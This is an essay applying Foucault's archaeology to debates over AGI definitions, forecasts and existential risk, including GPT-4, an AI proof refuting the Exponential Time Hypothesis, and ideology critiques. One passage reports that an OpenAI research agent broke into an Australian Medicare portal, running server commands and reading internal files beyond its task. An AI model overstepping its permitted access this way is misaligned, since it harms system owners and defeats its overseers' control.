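The film director Jean-Luc Godard said he did not much like Foucault, because Foucault tells us that people thought one thing in a certain period and something else from a certain date, and Godard wondered how anyone could be so sure. Peters (2021) takes this question seriously in *The Episteme and the Historical A Priori* and points out a danger of circular reasoning in *The Order of Things*. We treat various changes as effects of a deep break in thought only if we already believe in the break, but those changes are our only evidence for it.

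Peters thinks Foucault can avoid the circle by starting with single fields and asking what allows opponents to disagree. For example, a sociologist who relies on statistics and one who relies on interviews may argue fiercely about method, yet each usually accepts that the other is doing sociology. Foucault called this common ground the "historical a priori" of a field, meaning the conditions under which people in it actually came to make their statements. An analyst can therefore observe who answers whom and which objections they take seriously.

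Suppose two analysts separately study the same documents on AGI: Gubrud's paper, OpenAI's charter, the announcements about Microsoft and the main papers on benchmarks. One might conclude, as in the earlier analysis of AGI, that people form this object by comparing a machine with a person who can already do the job or sit the test. The other might conclude that people define AGI by what would follow from it, such as the loss of a licence, a new kind of war or the end of most jobs. Each rule fits many of the documents.

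Some differences of this kind would not have troubled Foucault. He thought natural history belongs to one network of relations when we compare it with grammar and economics, and to another when we compare it with the study of disease, and that neither network is privileged. But if two analysts compare the same things and still arrive at incompatible rules, at least one of them has probably read something into the documents.

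We could measure how far they agree. Suppose that each of them sorts 100 statements into those that fit a rule and those that do not, and that they agree on 80. If each puts half the statements in each pile, they would agree on about 50 by chance. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

κ = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6

A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. But this tests only whether two people can apply a rule they have been given. To test whether they would derive the same rule, we would need each of them to write one down before seeing the other's. Even then, two admirers of Foucault might agree only because they had learned from him what to look for.

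Foucault said he would be proved wrong if the relations he described in *The Order of Things* turned out to hold everywhere, in geometry and crystallography as well as in grammar. He would then have described the spirit of an age, which he had set out not to do. Critics could object that the book leaves out chemistry, cosmology and the study of the Bible, where people may have thought quite differently. Foucault replied that he had limited his analysis on purpose.

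The rule that people compare machines with human workers may be too general. Engineers have rated engines in horsepower since James Watt's time, comparing them with the animals they replaced. Chess programs are rated on the scale used for human players. If people measure most machines against whoever did the work before, this is a general habit of industrial societies and tells us little about AGI in particular. The analyst would need a narrower rule, for instance that people compare AGI with the whole range of human abilities at once.

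Tiisala's reading suggests another test. If a rule is a norm, people should object when somebody breaks it. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity as a yardstick, though it lacks a human standard. Jared Kaplan objected to it for other reasons, and he published his own company's figures. This counts against there being a rule that people must always measure advanced AI against human beings.

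A defender could reply, perhaps rightly, that the rule applies only to AGI and not to superintelligence. But if an analyst can redraw the boundary of a discourse whenever a document contradicts the rule, no document can count as evidence against it. It would be better to decide in advance which documents belong to the discourse, derive the rule from the older ones and then test it on the rest.

### Analysing a debate that is still under way

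Foucault used the word "archive" for the system that governs which statements can appear in a society and how they last, rather than for a collection of texts. He thought nobody could describe a whole society's archive, and that we cannot describe our own because "it is from within these rules that we speak". He thought the best discourses to analyse were those that "have just ceased to be ours", which are close enough to concern us but no longer seem natural.

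Dreyfus and Rabinow saw a dilemma for the archaeologist. If he speaks from inside an archive, his claims are products of rules he can't see, just like the claims he studies. If he could somehow stand outside, it is hard to see how he would understand anything. They argue that an analyst who does not grasp what is at issue cannot tell when two people have made the same statement. They are right that the analyst has to understand the debate. A person who knew nothing about contracts or computing would not notice that "AGI" served a different purpose in the agreement with Microsoft than at a research conference. But every historian has to understand the people he studies, and this does not prevent him from noticing things they missed.

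Foucault's statement is too strong if it means that people can't discover any of the rules they speak by. People write grammars of their own languages and check them against their own sense of what sounds wrong. Tiisala similarly describes archaeology as an attempt from within a practice to make its unstated norms thinkable for its participants. Such an attempt will always be incomplete, because the analyst relies on other norms while examining these.

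An ongoing debate even has an advantage, because an analyst can test a proposed rule on the people taking part. The analyst could show engineers, lawyers and officials sentences about AGI, some of which break the rule, and see which ones they reject or fail to understand. This would be much better evidence than a historian can usually get, since nobody can ask Esquirol which killers he would have refused to call monomaniacs.

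The disadvantages of studying a current discourse are that important documents may still be secret and that nobody knows which changes will last. Anyone who studied definitions of AGI from public sources in early 2024 would have missed the one based on profit, which the press did not report until that December. It is too early to tell whether Greg Brockman's announcement of an "AGI era" in September 2026 began a new way of speaking or only a few weeks of publicity.

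One part of the debate already meets Foucault's condition. From 2019 until April 2026, the arrival of AGI would have changed the legal rights of two companies, but it no longer would. An analyst can study this legal use of the term as something finished, while most of the people who negotiated it are still there to answer questions. We don't have the same distance from the habit of comparing machines with people, because we still do it. Someone who asks whether a model is as good as a doctor is poorly placed to notice what the comparison leaves out.

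## What the analysis leaves open about AI and its dangers

Suppose that an analyst found the rules by which people form AGI, superintelligence and existential risk as objects, and that other analysts agreed. We would understand the debate much better, but we would still not know how dangerous AI is. Someone who asks whether AGI is coming and whether to fear it is asking four questions at once, and they call for different evidence:

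| Question | What would answer it | What an account of the discourse adds |
|---|---|---|
| Does this system fall under a given definition? | the definition, and facts about the system | where the definition came from, who may apply it and what follows if they do |
| What can the system do? | tests and experience of its use | why people test some abilities and neglect others |
| What will later systems do? | trends, theories about their causes, and time | what a forecast means, and so what would make it come true |
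| Will they cause a catastrophe? | evidence about abilities, goals, access and defences | which dangers people have grouped together, and whose estimates get attention |

Foucault's kind of analysis helps most with definitions. It cannot settle the other three questions, because the rules of a discourse allow false statements as easily as true ones. MIRI and Marc Andreessen share several beliefs about intelligence and draw opposite conclusions from them. We cannot tell from the rules behind those beliefs which of the two is right about the future.

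What a system can do also doesn't depend on what its users think it does. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, in which experienced programmers used AI tools for some of their work. The programmers believed the tools had made them 20% faster, but they were 19% slower. Nobody could have discovered this mistake by studying how programmers talk. AI tools are much better now, so a new trial might well have a different result.

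Whether a system is AGI also doesn't settle whether it is dangerous. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) mentions an AI system that chemists had designed to find medicines. In 2022 researchers showed that they could easily repurpose it to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known before. That system isn't AGI under any definition in use, but it could help somebody kill a great many people.

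### "Sparks" in GPT-4

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft reported "sparks" of AGI in an early version of GPT-4. The model had answered questions in mathematics, law and medicine, and had written code that drew a recognisable unicorn. Aguilera Briones (2026) writes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that people largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

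The agreement was not complete. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training data, so critics complained that outsiders could not tell whether it had worked out an answer or reproduced a similar one from that data. More information could have settled this complaint, which concerns the model's abilities, but not the dispute over the word. Bubeck's group used a definition of intelligence that a group of psychologists had endorsed in 1994, which includes reasoning, planning and learning from experience. GPT-4 could do much of this except learn from experience, so whether it qualified again depended on how much weight people gave to lasting memory.

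Knowing how people formed AGI as an object also helps explain why the claim had so few consequences. Microsoft's researchers could write about sparks of AGI without risking the company's licence, because only OpenAI's board could decide that AGI had arrived.

Aguilera Briones examined a stronger claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on task performance, and failed under those based on levels of capability, psychologists' tests or how efficiently a system learns. It could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that the systems were replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, so someone else might get different results.

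Aguilera Briones expects better models will not end the dispute by themselves, because the definitions measure different things and reflect different judgements about what matters. This seems right while systems meet some definitions and fail others. But almost everyone, whatever their values, would accept a machine that could do any job, pass any psychologist's test and learn as quickly as a person. Benchmark scores have risen fast enough since 2025 to make such a machine a serious possibility. The dispute therefore persists partly because present systems are much better at some things than others.

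### How two forecasters can both be right

Sarma and colleagues found in 2026 that much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive also comes from differing definitions. They separate three events that people often confuse. A laboratory may have a system with a certain ability well before companies use such systems widely, and more time may pass before anyone can measure large effects on jobs, productivity or national security. A computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on work until 2045 may both be right.

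The delays can be long. After American factories first adopted electricity, productivity gains took two to four decades to appear across the sector. AI could spread faster, since companies can deliver it over the internet and a capable system might help with its own adoption.

The choice of definition affects policy too. In 2024 exercises, participants made very different recommendations depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

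Definitions cannot explain why AI researchers' forecasts moved earlier between two similar surveys in 2022 and 2023. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116, although the definitions were the same in both years. ChatGPT had come out between the surveys, and many respondents had probably changed their minds about the technology.

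Sarma and colleagues also found that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they share a definition. They disagree about whether developers can reach AGI by scaling up present methods, how quickly it would change the economy, and how fast progress would be once AI could do most AI research. An archaeologist in Foucault's sense might explain why these became the questions to ask, but has no special way to answer them. To answer the last one, we would need to know how much research AI already does inside the laboratories and whether this is speeding up results, and the laboratories own most of that information.

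### A proof and a break-in

Two events of 2026 stand whatever anyone calls them, although it also mattered how people described them.

In October OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which the computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, explains the hypothesis with a puzzle about switches. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The task is to set the switches so that they satisfy every rule, or to show that this is impossible. Ten switches have about 1,000 possible settings, and a few hundred switches have more settings than there are atoms in the observable universe. Computer scientists knew some shortcuts, but the work still grew exponentially with the number of switches.

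The hypothesis was that it always must. For some fixed number δ greater than zero, no method could solve every puzzle with *n* switches in fewer than roughly

2^(δ*n*)

steps. OpenAI's model found a method that, for large enough puzzles, needs fewer steps than this however small δ is. OpenAI had the proof checked step by step in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

The proof depends on definitions, as all mathematics does, and somebody has to check that the formal statement in Lean matches what people mean by the hypothesis. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, confirmed that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, for a weaker bound that still grows more slowly than any exponential. Once mathematicians have fixed the definitions, nobody can choose whether such a method exists.

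The choice of words affected what readers took the result to mean. Popular AI (2026) ran the headline *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* and then explained that the hypothesis was a conjecture, not a fundamental law. 许 wrote that the result shows there is a more efficient way to find solutions. This is true if puzzles can be any size, but Szeider calculated that even the best version of the method tries every possibility unless a puzzle has at least 2^131071 switches or rules. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store such a puzzle. In Foucault's terms, "this method is a shortcut" is two statements with different referentials, a true one about all possible puzzles and a false one about the puzzles anybody could write down.

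Mathematicians also distinguish between having a proof and understanding it. OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to lead the effort to understand, check and publish the result, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable, so the group rewrote it before publication. OpenAI's team plans to set up a working group to produce a proof that people can read from beginning to end.

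The other event was a break-in by an OpenAI agent in the early hours of 19 June, while it was doing assigned research on medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It ran commands on the server through the public interface, read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

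OpenAI reported this on 10 September in an email about a "security vulnerability", sent to an address for tips from the public. Staff at the agency found the email in a daily sweep the next afternoon and treated the problem as a security vulnerability, testing whether the fault was real and working on repairing it. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email.

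Public descriptions were more dramatic. On 24 September, Coker wrote in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) that an agent had "hacked" the site. Four days later, OpenAI apologised for unauthorised access in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and called it "a new kind of cyber incident". By 6 October, The Straits Times was describing a "rogue" model in *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

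If the breach is described as a vulnerability, it is a server fault that technicians can repair. If it is described as a hack, people will want to know who is responsible, and if it is described as the work of a rogue machine, they may want a law about AI. The Australian government has since set up a taskforce, and the breach strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027. The wording of the email may have slowed the response a little, but most of the delay came earlier, because OpenAI did not document the breach until August and then took almost a month to report it.

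A description can also be misleading. OpenAI had run the agent without the usual safeguards, but "rogue" suggests a machine that turned against its makers. On both the constitutive and the realist readings, the server would have released the same files even if everyone had called the event a test.

### Things that do not exist yet

The proof and the break-in have already happened. Superintelligence does not exist, so a person who says that it will escape human control is not referring to anything that exists now. This claim differs from a sentence about the golden mountain because it is a forecast about the actual future, and superintelligence may come to exist. Philosophers since Aristotle have argued over whether "There will be a sea battle tomorrow" is already true or false today, but whoever is right, people on the coast will know by tomorrow night whether the battle took place.

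Forecasters need clear definitions even more than doctors did. On the causal theory of reference, doctors could talk about tuberculosis while misunderstanding it, because they had patients in front of them. No superintelligence exists yet to point to, so only a description can settle what the word refers to. If future machines fit only half of that description, we may be unable to say whether the forecast came true.

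Forecasting websites deal with this by stating in advance what will count as AGI. In 2020, the median forecast on one of them, Metaculus, was that AGI would arrive in about 2070. By early 2026, it was about 2033. Sarma and colleagues warn that a checkable definition is usually narrower, and so easier to meet, than what most people have in mind. The forecasts on such sites are therefore probably too early for anyone who means something broader by AGI.

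A mathematical problem is a much clearer target. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a prize of a million dollars. A quarter of the experts put the chance of AI solving one by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at only 30%. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that OpenAI published a solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow, that September. We can therefore score these forecasts. A common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

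(0.81 − 1)² ≈ 0.04

(0.30 − 1)² = 0.49

A lower score is better, so the bolder experts did well. A single result does not prove that the others reasoned badly, because events with a 30% chance happen fairly often. But a long series of such questions would show who forecasts well.

Nobody can score forecasts of human extinction in this way, because no one would be left to score them if it happened, and another year of survival is compatible with almost any estimate. Researchers can score forecasts of earlier steps, such as AI agents breaking into computer systems, but they then have to argue about how much evidence those steps provide about extinction. Forecasts about AI may also affect the outcome, but they can still be wrong.

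### Ideology and error

Because people cannot check most forecasts of catastrophe, they often argue about the forecasters instead, and about whose interests the forecasts serve. Foucault considered arguments of this kind near the end of his 1969 book, under the heading of ideology. The word here means, roughly, ideas that serve the interests of a social class or help to keep it in power. Althusser had drawn a sharp line between ideology and science. Foucault was willing to say, broadly, that political economy served the bourgeoisie and bore the mark of its origins even in its concepts. But he did not think this settled whether it was a science, and he made four claims:

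1. A discourse can be ideological and scientific at once. Few discourses gave ideology as much room as clinical medicine and political economy, but this is not a good enough reason to treat everything in them as mistaken.
2. Contradictions and gaps in a theory may be signs that it serves an ideological purpose. To find out how, the analyst has to study the rules by which people form statements in the field.
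3. People can correct the errors in a discourse without ending its ideological role, which does not shrink as they become more rigorous.
4. Anyone who wants to expose or change that role should examine how the discourse forms its objects, ways of speaking, concepts and theories. Looking for hidden philosophical assumptions is not enough.

Medicine makes these claims plausible. What doctors said about disease raised their standing with courts and governments, and much of it was also true. So evidence that a discourse serves someone's interests is not enough to show that it is inaccurate. But Foucault denied only that ideology is a sufficient reason to reject a discourse, and a person could accept this while still treating ideology as a reason for suspicion.

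### Is existential risk only ideology?

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that the story of existential risk "functions less as science than as ideology". On this view, governments focus on a danger they cannot yet regulate, and the largest companies present themselves as the only credible guardians of safety. The public comes to accept present harms as necessary to avoid a future disaster, while a few firms gain control of most of the world's computing power.

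Besides citing these effects, El Louadi argues that, sixty years after Good's paper, nobody had observed a machine that kept improving itself without people, or one that people could not correct. It is fair to ask for such evidence, but some of the article's figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a standard exam-style test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. El Louadi takes this as a sign of diminishing returns. According to Sarma and colleagues, however, scores on this test had risen from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% by 2024, and human experts reach about 90%. Models near the top of a test can gain few more points, however much they improve.

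Some of the evidence is also out of date. El Louadi found no acceleration in how well models predict text, but Cotra and Denain have since found a large acceleration in OpenAI's figures. In June 2026, an agent asked only to research spending broke into a government server. Both fall well short of an intelligence explosion or a machine that people cannot correct, but they make "none observed" a weaker argument than it was in 2025.

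El Louadi argues further that so many years without an explosion should make us more sceptical. How much more depends on whether we should have expected to see one by now. Let *H* be Good's hypothesis and *E* the fact that no explosion has happened so far. Bayes' rule gives

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*E*)

Suppose that someone at first gave the hypothesis a 10% chance. Suppose too that, if it is true, an explosion can start only once machines do most AI research, so that there was a 90% chance of seeing nothing yet. If it is false, we were certain to see nothing. The new estimate is

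(0.90 × 0.10) / (0.90 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.90) ≈ 0.09

Sixty years without an explosion would then lower the estimate only from 10% to about 9%.

Showing who benefits does not by itself lower the estimate any further, since a company can use a true warning to win favourable rules as easily as a false one. El Louadi is right that companies may profit from the subject and that people harmed today need protection now. But both points would hold even if the danger of extinction were real, so they cannot show that it is not.

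### Is the critique irrelevant?

Someone who fears extinction might answer that none of this matters, because whether AI will kill us does not depend on who profits from saying so. Swoboda and colleagues do not go that far, but they provide some of the best support for this answer. They examine the argument that talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms. As they reconstruct it, its proponents claim that such talk attracts investment to AI, gives executives too much influence over policy and shifts the attention of companies and politicians to future problems.

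Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that talk of existential risk caused the investment in AI. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. More money could also pay for work on both present and future harms. AI executives signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but so did academics, politicians and others with no obvious stake in the industry.

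Even if the argument about distraction succeeded, it would support a conclusion about attention, not about how likely a catastrophe is. The person who calls the critique irrelevant is right on this point. Likewise, Uuk's work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks, is not a reason to reject the paper, because readers can check its reasoning for themselves.

People's interests matter much more when readers cannot check their claims. Anyone with the right software can run OpenAI's Lean proof, so OpenAI's motives have no bearing on whether the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. We have to rely on people's judgement for the probability of extinction, so it is reasonable to ask who they are and what they stand to gain. Sarma and colleagues give an example about timelines. Large technology firms invest more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure, and the firms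 that invest the most are often the ones that make the boldest forecasts. Anyone who treats the investment and the forecasts as independent evidence that AGI is near will therefore be too confident.

The critique can also reveal dangers that nobody is estimating. Surveys produce probabilities only for the outcomes researchers thought to ask about. If the people who formed the field overlooked a way AI could do great harm, they could forecast carefully for years without noticing it. Someone who studies how they chose their objects, or who has already suffered the harm, might notice it sooner.
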